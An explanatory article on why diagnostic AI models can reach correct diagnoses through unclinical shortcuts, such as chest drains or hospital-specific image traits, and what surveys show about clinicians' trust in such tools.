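# Clinician trust in AI diagnosis: why models that reach correct diagnoses by unclinical patterns are hard to audit

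## What do doctors and diagnostic AI each go by when they name a disease?

Diagnostic AI is software that uses patient data, such as an X-ray or blood results, to name a disease or estimate its probability. Developers mostly judge these systems by how often they are right. But a system can be right while relying on something no doctor would accept as evidence. The usual example is the diagnosis of a collapsed lung.

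In pneumothorax, air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. It can kill, and *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* notes that the American College of Radiology wants clinicians to hear of it within minutes. Doctors commonly treat it with a drain, a tube they push through the chest wall to let the air out. The hospital then takes more X-rays to check on the lung, and the tube is visible in them. So a large collection of X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" contains many images of patients who have already been diagnosed and treated.

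In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a copy of CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes by eye and found that a great many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. In the test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs did have a drain, so the model could score well overall while doing much worse on the rest. It worked best on collapsed lungs that doctors had already found. The patients without drains most need help, because an untreated collapsed lung is life-threatening and a treated one is usually harmless.

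### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

A doctor who sees a breathless patient collects findings from the patient's account, the examination and the tests, and weighs them using knowledge of how diseases work. In a collapsed lung, for example, air around the lung pushes it away from the chest wall, so the doctor expects faint breath sounds on that side and, on the X-ray, a thin line at the lung's edge with no lung markings beyond it. If an expected finding is missing, the doctor considers the disease less likely.

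The other factor is the prior probability, which is how likely the disease was before the new finding. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of people with a disease and in 10% of people without it. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, a positive result makes it 90% likely. In a screening programme where 1 person in 100 has it, the same result makes it only about 8% likely, because among 1,000 people the test gives 9 true positives and 99 false ones. Bayes' theorem is the rule for this calculation. Most doctors approximate the result. Few work it out on paper, and they could hardly do it in their heads, because working memory holds only four or five items at a time, as Greengrass (2026) points out in *Transforming clinical reasoning*.

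Experienced doctors often skip these steps and recognise the case as one recognises a face. Greengrass gives the example of chest pain spreading to the arm, which a clinician may judge to be a heart attack without being able to explain all of the reasoning. Because clinicians are unaware of most of this process, they cannot easily tell whether the rule of thumb behind it is incomplete or wrong.

In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), Raat, Farr and colleagues asked radiologists to rate mammograms from 0 to 100 for the chance that the woman had cancer or would soon develop it. One group saw each image for half a second. Another could look for as long as they liked but had to go by their first impression. Some mammograms showed nothing that a radiologist would have acted on at the time, but came from women who developed cancer two or three years later. The radiologists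 did better than chance and better than untrained students, though the signal was weak and extra time did not strengthen it.

Raat and colleagues review earlier experiments in which radiologists detected a signal even in the healthy breast opposite a cancer. The radiologists scored about 0.6 on d′, where 0 is guessing, compared with 1.9 when they could study abnormal and normal mammograms freely. Nobody knows what they are detecting. Breast density does not explain the signal, but blurring away the fine detail nearly eliminates it.

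This kind of expertise also depends on familiar conditions. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, radiologists who could grasp a chest X-ray in a split second did worse when it was upside down, however long they looked.

Doctors, like AI, sometimes cannot give reasons for a diagnosis. But radiologists have a way to check their first impressions that AI lacks. They ordinarily follow a first impression by searching the image for a lesion, and a colleague can look at the same spot and disagree.

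### The systems and how they learn

An image classifier takes a picture, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for each disease on its list. AI that reads images can help doctors find disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how clinicians perform with AI, reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when radiologists read the images in the standard way.

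Other systems estimate a patient's risk of a disease from the vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and billing codes in the health record. Hundreds of US hospitals installed one of these, the Epic Sepsis Model, to warn staff of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection.

Language models read and write text, and vision-language models also accept images. A doctor can type in a case history, attach an X-ray and ask for a list of likely diagnoses. Many of these models also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before or with their answer. In a trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4, a model from 2023, already scored 92% on written cases, while doctors using their usual reference works scored 74% on the same cases.

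Image classifiers and record-based predictors mostly learn from labelled examples. During training, a program feeds the model an image, measures the gap between the model's output and the label, and adjusts millions of internal numbers to make the next output closer. This gap is called the loss. For an image labelled "pneumothorax", the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to pneumothorax. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, whether the improvement came from the edge of the lung or from the tube, because the label marks neither. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that such training picks any feature that is enough to tell the classes apart in the data at hand.

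A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, but that training doesn't specify how to reach the answer either. Starting with a large image model trained on millions of other pictures doesn't help much. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, note that if a drain is recognisable in the image and associated with the label, nothing prevents a classifier built on such a model from relying on it.

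### Shortcuts, confounders and tests

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a diagnosis that comes from how the data arose rather than from the disease. A shortcut is such a correlation that a model uses to make a diagnosis. It predicts the diagnosis in the training data, but it can fail elsewhere because the feature is not evidence of the disease. For example, *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes collections of skin images in which sticking plasters appear mostly beside harmless moles. Models trained on these images learn to associate plasters with harmless moles, and may then classify a melanoma beside a plaster as benign.

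Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues at length. A program that counts how many patients received a drain last year should look for the tube, but one meant to find collapsed lungs in the emergency department should not.

A confounder is a third factor that affects both the input and how often the disease occurs in the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token that the hospital's staff placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone. Here the hospital is the confounder and the token is the shortcut. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the misleading feature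 itself, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against this. The distinction matters because some shortcuts involve no confounder. For example, doctors may treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and a model can then identify the condition from the drain, but this works only if someone has already treated the patient.

Developers normally report the results of an internal test, which uses new cases from the hospitals that supplied the training data. An external test uses cases from other hospitals. The metal token would help the pneumonia classifier in an internal test, but in an external test it would mislead the classifier or have no effect.

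Such tests often measure the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and hospitals had been using it without anyone noticing how poor it was.

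### Where unclinical patterns come from

An unclinical pattern is any pattern a model uses that clinicians would not cite as a reason for the diagnosis. The term includes both shortcuts and signs of disease that medicine has not yet recognised.

Some of these patterns are artefacts of how the images were made or gathered. Besides plasters, *Ensuring medical AI safety* mentions rulers and the watermarks that scanning devices add. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, some chest X-ray models picked up the typeface a hospital used for its annotations. A typeface has nothing to do with the patient's body, and a model that depends on one can fail when the hospital changes its software.

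Others are traces of what clinicians have already thought or done. One is the drain, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call a "healthcare process variable". Health records contain many more. An order for a blood culture usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a sepsis predictor could rely on the order instead of the patient's condition. Unlike a link between typeface and disease, the link between care and disease may well hold at the next hospital, since doctors there order cultures and fit drains too, but it fails for patients nobody has diagnosed yet.

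How an X-ray was taken can also reveal something about the patient's condition. Some of the COVID-19 models relied on whether staff had used a portable machine while the patient lay down, which reflects someone's judgement that the patient was too ill to stand.

Some patterns are real biological signs that clinicians do not know. The half-second signal in mammograms is a parallel, although in that case people detect it. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports one hypothesis, that the signal comes from changes in the texture of the breast tissue of women at higher risk. A radiologist would find a model's reliance on such texture as strange as reliance on a sticking plaster, but the texture would be part of the patient and would still be there if she were scanned at another hospital. How far doctors should trust a system that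 works this way is disputed.

These cases look alike to the doctor at the screen, who sees a correct diagnosis with no reason they would recognise, but they call for different precautions. A hospital can catch a model that relies on typeface by testing it on the hospital's own X-rays. A model that relies on drains would pass that test unless somebody counted the treated and untreated patients separately. An engineer who removes every pattern that doctors find odd might also remove a real early warning of cancer.

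### Explanations and trust

Finding out which kind of pattern a model uses takes an audit, which examines what the model relies on and not only how often it is right. Auditors may use a heat map (also called a saliency map), which marks the parts of an image said to have influenced the output most. They may also make a counterfactual image, a copy with one feature changed. For example, they might erase the chest drain, leave the lung unchanged, and see whether the model's score drops. With a language model, auditors can also read its written reasoning.

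All of these can mislead, because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the output, while a plausible one sounds right to the reader. Suppose a model calls an X-ray a pneumothorax because of the drain, but the accompanying text points to a thin lung edge at the top of the left chest. The edge may really be there, and a radiologist would find the explanation plausible, but it is not faithful. Sánchez warns that explanations computed after the prediction are approximations, that different methods can contradict each other on the same case, and that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones.

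Ideally, a doctor's trust is calibrated, meaning the doctor relies on a system where it is reliable and not where it is unreliable. A doctor who knows about the drain problem might let the model sort follow-up X-rays on the ward but disregard its all-clear for a patient who has just arrived with chest pain. Sending that patient home because of the all-clear would be over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the same doctor, now suspicious of the model, dismisses a correct alert about a small collapse.

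Over-reliance can come from haste or from ignorance of a system's limits. Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, which researchers first described in aviation. In the emergency department, a doctor with this bias might hear faint breath sounds on one side of the chest, read "no pneumothorax" on the screen, and trust the screen.

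## Do clinicians distrust AI diagnosis, and what reasons do they give?

Most clinicians now use AI at work, including many who say they do not trust it. In November 2026 the polling firm Gallup and West Health, a US health-policy organisation, published a survey of 1,007 clinicians. Of those surveyed, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had any formal training in it (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). Among primary care doctors, 76% used it to look up symptoms or conditions, and 53% had used it to review test results or images.

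The figures do not establish Thompson's headline claim that doctors are less comfortable with AI than patients are. In the poll, 56% of patients said they would accept AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a doctor could override. The 36% figure for doctors is the share who thought most of their patients would accept this. A doctor who is comfortable with AI could still doubt that most patients would accept it.

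In a March 2026 survey of US doctors and nurses, 74% were concerned about losing skill and 74% about hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent. Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells medical reference works, published the survey, and trade outlets including Fierce Healthcare reported it (*Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, 2026). The research firm Ipsos polled 203 physicians and 152 nurses from 11 to 14 March, according to TechTarget. Wolters Kluwer defined loss of skill as over-reliance on AI that weakens clinicians' skills and their ability to spot its errors. People with this concern expect doctors to trust AI too much, which is different from distrusting a diagnosis themselves. In the same survey, 74% of the doctors used generative AI at work at least weekly, up from 38% in 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *Clinical AI tool adoption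 is rapidly growing*).

The American Medical Association's latest survey, the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), covered 1,692 physicians and ran from 15 January to 2 February 2026. It counted 81% as aware of or using AI, made up of the 72% who named at least one use and the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered. Of those surveyed, 76% thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, and they expected it to help most with diagnosis and efficiency. Still, 40% were as concerned as they were excited.

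Clinicians are less positive about AI when surveys ask directly whether they trust it. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, and only 37% called AI tools trustworthy (Rai, *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*). The share was 54% in Japan and 49% in China, but 21% in the UK and 19% in the US. In a survey of more than 600 US health professionals by the medical publisher Healio, 34% had low or very low trust in AI (Healio, *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers*, 2026).

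All of these surveys asked about AI in general or about generative AI, so a doctor answering them may have been thinking of ChatGPT or software that writes up consultations. None of the figures measures how much clinicians trust a program that reads X-rays.

### The reasons clinicians give

Accuracy is the most common concern in these surveys. Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, polled 3,151 of its members between November 2025 and January 2026. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 71% were concerned about the accuracy and reliability of AI's output and 48% about legal and regulatory uncertainty. In Healio's survey, 70% worried about accuracy, 59% about legal liability and 59% about over-reliance. Survey answers like these don't explain why someone doubts a system, so researchers have interviewed small groups of clinicians.

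Some clinicians doubt AI because they have seen too little evidence that it works. In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors said it was important that a trusted body had validated a tool and kept monitoring it. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 cancer care professionals and one developer of medical AI. One participant said that a good study with many patients and clear results wins over sceptics. Others found it laborious to validate the same tool again in each city of one region, though they conceded that a result from one place may not hold in another. The case of the Epic Sepsis Model supports clinicians who insist on local evidence.

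Other clinicians remember software that failed them. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) between December 2023 and April 2024. They asked about programs that interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most of the clinicians distrusted these programs. A junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine reported a STEMI, a serious kind of heart attack: "for the life of me, I could not see the STEMI". Several others had learned during their training to ignore the automated reading. Yet the same people were hopeful about newer AI, which they regarded as a different kind of thing, so their distrust of the programs they knew did not extend to automation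 in general.

Most of the NHS clinicians had no particular wish to understand how an algorithm reached its decision as long as it was highly accurate, although researchers often name the inability to see this (opacity) as a main barrier. An emergency doctor said "I actually want to know less", because staff already have too much to take in. Others pointed out that an experienced doctor's reading of an ECG is also partly gut instinct. The clinicians did value a display that coloured the ECG trace to show what the program had found, and a few wanted explanations so they could learn a system's weaknesses or reassure patients. The interviewers had defined explainability strictly, as the ability to follow every step of the algorithm, and more clinicians might have supported it under a looser definition.

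These clinicians' condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a doctor who accepts accuracy in place of an explanation needs to know which patients the accuracy figure covers, as the collapsed-lung model showed. The coloured display may also lead clinicians to trust the system too much. One clinician said that seeing the right part of the trace highlighted automatically gave more weight to whatever the system concluded. Here explicit rules produced the display, so the colours did reflect what the program had computed, but a heat map from an image classifier is not guaranteed to do so.

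Psychologists at a Danish online clinic cared more about the system's reasons than the ECG interviewees did. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) had them try a model that uses patients' questionnaires to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder or one of two kinds of phobia. The psychologists trusted the model more when the screen showed how uncertain it was and listed the points for and against a suggestion, much as they would weigh them. Kelly and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from the system's reasoning looking right to the user, and extrinsic when it comes from the system's record. Most of the ECG interviewees would have accepted a good record alone, while the psychologists wanted continuing evaluation data as well as reasons. Intrinsic trust is easier to gain undeservedly, because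 a plausible explanation is enough.

Clinicians also judge a system by whether it agrees with them. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Wu, Vera and colleagues showed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk that treatment will stop suppressing the virus. The staff looked first for the laboratory values they normally use, and said a good model would also need data on homelessness, money and family support. Wu and colleagues report that participants wanted explanations mainly when the prediction differed from their own view. The one participant quoted on this point would ask why if the AI rated a patient high-risk and they thought the risk was moderate, but probably would not ask if the AI agreed with them.

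That is one person's view, and the mock-up showed fixed, illustrative risk levels, so nobody had to settle a real disagreement. Other participants wanted a breakdown of the risk regardless, because it would tell them what to fix, such as a patient's lack of transport. But if many doctors ask for reasons only when they disagree, they will rarely catch a model using a shortcut. A model that recognises a collapsed lung by the drain used to treat it will usually agree with the doctor about patients who have a drain, so the doctor will have no reason to question it.

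Clinicians' concern about liability seems to depend on their work. The AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory steps by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear rules on liability had the best average rank, and 31% of doctors put them first. The HIV staff who raised the subject were mostly prescribers. Several of the cancer care professionals, however, thought the question was settled, whatever the law may require, because a doctor checks the output and answers for it. One said, "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI".

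Some complaints have little to do with whether the AI is right. The HIV mock-up numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, so some staff could not tell when a result was from. Khumalo and Alaqra heard about radiologists who resisted a tool because nobody had informed them early on, although other institutions had accepted it. Doctors also fear that AI will erode clinical skills, which is a reason to limit its use but not to doubt its answers. In the AMA survey, 70% were concerned about the skills of students and trainees, but only 28% about their own.

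### Which uses clinicians adopt

Doctors have taken up AI fastest for reading and paperwork. In the AMA survey, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. By comparison, 17% used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12%. Among doctors who considered the use relevant to their practice, 70% were already using AI for research summaries or expected to by the end of the year, compared with 45% for assistive diagnosis.

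Usage records show a similar pattern. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied how US clinicians used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent it 270 million queries over that time. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 13.9% of the queries were about diagnosis, which would be about 37 million. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably less able to spot a wrong answer.

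Clinicians distrust AI diagnosis partly because a wrong diagnosis may not show until the patient gets worse. Mistakes in some other tasks are easier to catch and fix. A doctor can check a summary against the paper it came from, or correct a bad sentence in a letter. Khumalo and Alaqra's participants found software that outlines organs on a scan easy to accept because a radiologist can redraw a wrong outline by hand.

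Clinicians also distinguish between tasks within diagnosis. The Danish psychologists would rely on their model for low-risk screening before an interview if it had safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. The NHS clinicians disagreed about whether ECG software should name a disease or only mark what looks abnormal. One objected that software given only the ECG lacks the context for a diagnosis.

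Factors other than distrust could also explain this. Some practices may have no diagnostic tool to use, and psychiatrists have few images to read. The doctors the AMA surveyed also expected diagnosis to be one of the areas where AI would help most, which would be surprising if they distrusted it.

An employer's lack of support for AI may affect which tools clinicians choose. In Healio's survey, 40% of professionals whose organisations did not support AI used it anyway. Of these, 89% used general products such as ChatGPT, compared with 76% of AI users at organisations that supported it.

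### Why stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour

Clinicians who distrust AI seem to use it less, though many still use it. In Healio's survey, 44% of those with low or very low trust used AI in their practice at least occasionally. These users make up about 15% of all respondents (44% of 34%). Since 70% of all respondents used AI, the other 55% must come from the 66% who did not report low trust, so about 83% of that group used it, assuming Healio counted use the same way in both figures. Healio's press release concludes that low trust is no deterrent, but these figures suggest otherwise. The survey cannot show which came first, and low use could itself lead to distrust, because people who avoid AI have had little chance to find it useful.

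Comparisons between professions do not fit even this pattern. According to *Clinician of the Future*, Elsevier's own account of its 2026 survey, 57% of doctors and 41% of nurses used AI for work. But 42% of nurses considered AI tools trustworthy, compared with 37% of all clinicians, so doctors used AI more than nurses did and trusted it less. Clinicians also rated AI built for medicine as more reliable than general-purpose AI. Yet among those who used AI at work, 56% used general-purpose tools frequently or always, and only 34% used clinical tools that often.

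Clinicians can have ordinary reasons for using AI they distrust. A doctor who distrusts a chatbot's list of possible diagnoses may still find on it a disease they had forgotten. A busy doctor may use a tool because it saves time, without thinking highly of it. And someone who calls AI untrustworthy may only mean that its answers need checking, which is sensible and compatible with daily use. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Doximity survey in which more than half of US physicians reported using AI daily, though they still worried about its accuracy.

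Attitudes also change with use, sometimes without the user noticing. Khumalo and Alaqra's participants said that clinicians may start out sceptical and later feel uneasy when AI has not also reviewed an exam. A few had seen colleagues accept the AI's finding over their own assessment, an example of automation bias. Clinicians who do this may sincerely say in a survey that they always check the AI's findings. Researchers therefore have to test whether clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis by giving them one and observing what they do, as they have in several experiments.

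## How does a model learn to be right for the wrong reason?

The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals illustrates how a model acquires a shortcut. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

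Zech and colleagues trained copies of CheXNet on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. The copy trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The model did no better on patients from Mount Sinai or the NIH alone than it did in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on the NIH's. The 0.931 that makes its Indiana result look worse appeared only when the test mixed patients from both hospitals.

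### How the hospital alone produces a high AUC

Imagine a program that never looks at the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. When a patient with pneumonia and one without get the same score, the AUC counts the tie as half. For a score with only two values, this works out as:

AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

The true positive rate is the share of pneumonia X-rays that get the high score. Mount Sinai's 14,515 get it and the NIH's 1,353 don't, so the rate is 14,515 / 15,868, or 0.915. The false positive rate is the share of the other X-rays that get the high score, which is 27,881 / 138,648, or 0.201. The AUC is (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues did this calculation on their test set and got 0.861, higher than the real model's AUC at any single hospital.

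The AUC is so high because in 73% of the pairs it compares, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from the NIH, so ranking by hospital puts them in the right order. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital and the program can only guess. It gets the order wrong in the remaining 2%.

The published AUCs imply that the real model ordered about 98% or more of those easy pairs correctly, compared with 73% to 81% of pairs from within one hospital. Mount Sinai's patients may have been sicker, which would be a legitimate reason for some of the easy pairs to be easy. But a doctor choosing whom to treat first is comparing patients in the same hospital, so the model's accuracy on the easy pairs doesn't help.

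### Did the model really use the hospital?

A model can use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal token that marks left and right helped, but covering it would not have prevented identification. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image were enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the network detected small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

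The same problem can arise within a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognizing the department could help a model predict the disease. The researchers only later learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

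This shows that a network can recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model did so. To test that, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. They then trained a model on each group.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
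|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, and the model did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test data. As the rates diverged, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The researchers changed only the link between hospital and pneumonia, so that link must have caused the internal gain. The gain appeared whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so a peculiarity of Mount Sinai's images cannot explain it.

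The fall in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia X-rays. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group and 0.552 to 0.730 for the group in the top row. But the internal gain clearly did not carry over to Indiana.

The hospital is a confounder here because it affects both the image, through its machines, tokens and software, and the pneumonia rate, through the patients it treats. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. As a result, features of the image that have nothing to do with the lungs are correlated with pneumonia. If the same patient had an X-ray at both hospitals, the images would carry different traces of the hospital even though the patient's pneumonia was the same.

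A model can use a shortcut and still learn something about the disease. In Indiana, the copy trained on both hospitals did somewhat better than the copies trained on only one (0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756), though with so few cases this could be chance. A buyer who relied on the 0.931 would have overestimated the model, even if it was the best of the three.

### Why training favours easy features

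Using the hospital to predict pneumonia was correct by the standard that training applies, which is a lower average loss. About 10% of the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, and a model that predicted from this overall rate alone would have an average loss of 0.33. A model that used each hospital's own rate would lower the loss to 0.22 without learning anything about lungs.

Doctors also use local disease rates as prior probabilities, but a doctor who moves to Indiana knows to start from a different rate. The classifier has the rates of two hospitals mixed into millions of internal numbers, along with whatever it has learned about lungs.

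Whether a model uses a feature depends partly on how well the feature predicts the label and partly on how easily the model can extract it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these predictivity and availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines predictivity as the fraction of examples in which the feature matches the label. Availability is harder to measure. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* reviews earlier experiments in which networks typically relied on whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to extract before training began. A chest drain may be more available than a collapsed lung because the drain is a thick line with sharp edges, while the edge of the lung can be very faint.

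Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of this kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned their positions, even though shape would have worked just as well in training. They add that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

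A model may learn a shortcut even when the data contain a perfectly reliable sign of the disease. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made artificial data with one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it in 90% of cases but was ten times larger in the input, and 298 features of pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. On new data, where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the model got fewer than 40% right, although the perfect feature alone would have been enough to classify every case correctly.

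This happens because training on such data tends towards the smallest weights that still separate every training case by a set margin. The shortcut feature has large values, so a small weight on it is enough to classify most cases correctly, and the model can memorise the exceptions by their noise. A collapsed-lung model could use the chest drain to diagnose most patients and memorise the few training images without one, but memorising those images would not help it diagnose a new patient who has no drain.

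Researchers disagree about how much of the preference this explains. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the preference persisted when they controlled the margin. In their analysis, features shared by the largest clusters of training examples keep a strong influence on the output even after training. The network's design also affects the preference. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), a different activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) moved networks towards other features, but with enough training they returned to relying mainly on simple ones.

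More data can help or hurt. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the best rule is the one that needs the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits to describe the rule and the bits to correct its errors on every case. Suppose a rule based on the lungs takes 10,000 more bits to describe than one based on a shortcut, but saves 0.1 bit of correction per X-ray. The lung rule needs fewer bits in total only after 100,000 X-rays.

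Marty and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits with misleading colours or watermarks. With more data, networks in one set-up switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape, but networks in another switched from shape to complicated watermarks that revealed which source an image came from. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched closely matched the predictions (correlation 0.976). The watermarks are analogous to the hospital in the pneumonia case, so more X-rays from the same two hospitals might only have strengthened the pneumonia model's shortcut.

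### How labels and extra diagnoses add shortcuts

Few radiologists have time to label 100,000 X-rays, so developers usually use software to extract labels from the written reports. Radiologists write those reports for the doctor who ordered the X-ray, so they tend to mention what matters for that patient at the time and leave out borderline findings that would change nothing, as *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* explains. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found a large gap between what radiologists saw in 1,000 chest X-ray studies and what they had reported. A model trained on such labels partly learns to predict what radiologists consider worth mentioning.

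Many labels are also wrong. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, four doctors checked a random sample from two large public collections, one of them the NIH's, and found the labels 65% to 80% accurate. Random errors mostly make learning harder. Errors that vary by hospital are worse, because they make recognising the hospital even more useful for predicting the label. Zech and colleagues' software counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia even if the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the one for the NIH or Indiana. Identical lungs could therefore get different labels depending on the hospital.

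Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that X-ray models do badly on collections they weren't trained on more because the labels differ than because the images do. Their models recognised enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs well across collections but did poorly on pneumonia when the NIH's labels were involved. If the images were the main problem, most diagnoses should have suffered. When others relabelled some of the NIH's X-rays, agreement with the original pneumonia labels was as low as 10% by F1 score, where 100% is perfect. Cohen and colleagues suggest calling the output of a model trained on the NIH's pneumonia labels "NIH Pneumonia".

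Differing labels may well explain some of the poor results between the NIH and Mount Sinai, but not the results of the five-group experiment, where the labelling rules stayed the same and only the split of cases changed.

Developers also tend to train one network on many diagnoses at once, as Zech and colleagues did with nine, because this is efficient and often improves accuracy. But very ill patients often have several conditions and are X-rayed lying down, so a feature that shows only that the patient is very ill lowers the loss for many diagnoses. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoentMod* that a network can learn such a feature more easily than the signs of each disease. When they edited a disease into normal X-rays, the four models they tested also raised their scores for other diseases.

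Training a separate model for each diagnosis does not solve this. *Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models* (2022) compared a single-diagnosis model with one trained on several diagnoses at once, using chest CT scans. The single-diagnosis model had the better AUC for nodules, which are small spots in the lung, but it achieved this by detecting larger, more obvious diseases that often accompanied the nodules rather than the nodules themselves.

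### Why equally accurate models can rely on different features

In the pneumonia study, the shortcut improved the internal score, so training tended to favor models that used it. In other cases, a shortcut and a real sign of disease do equally well on the internal test, and which one the model uses depends partly on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data but may behave differently on other data.

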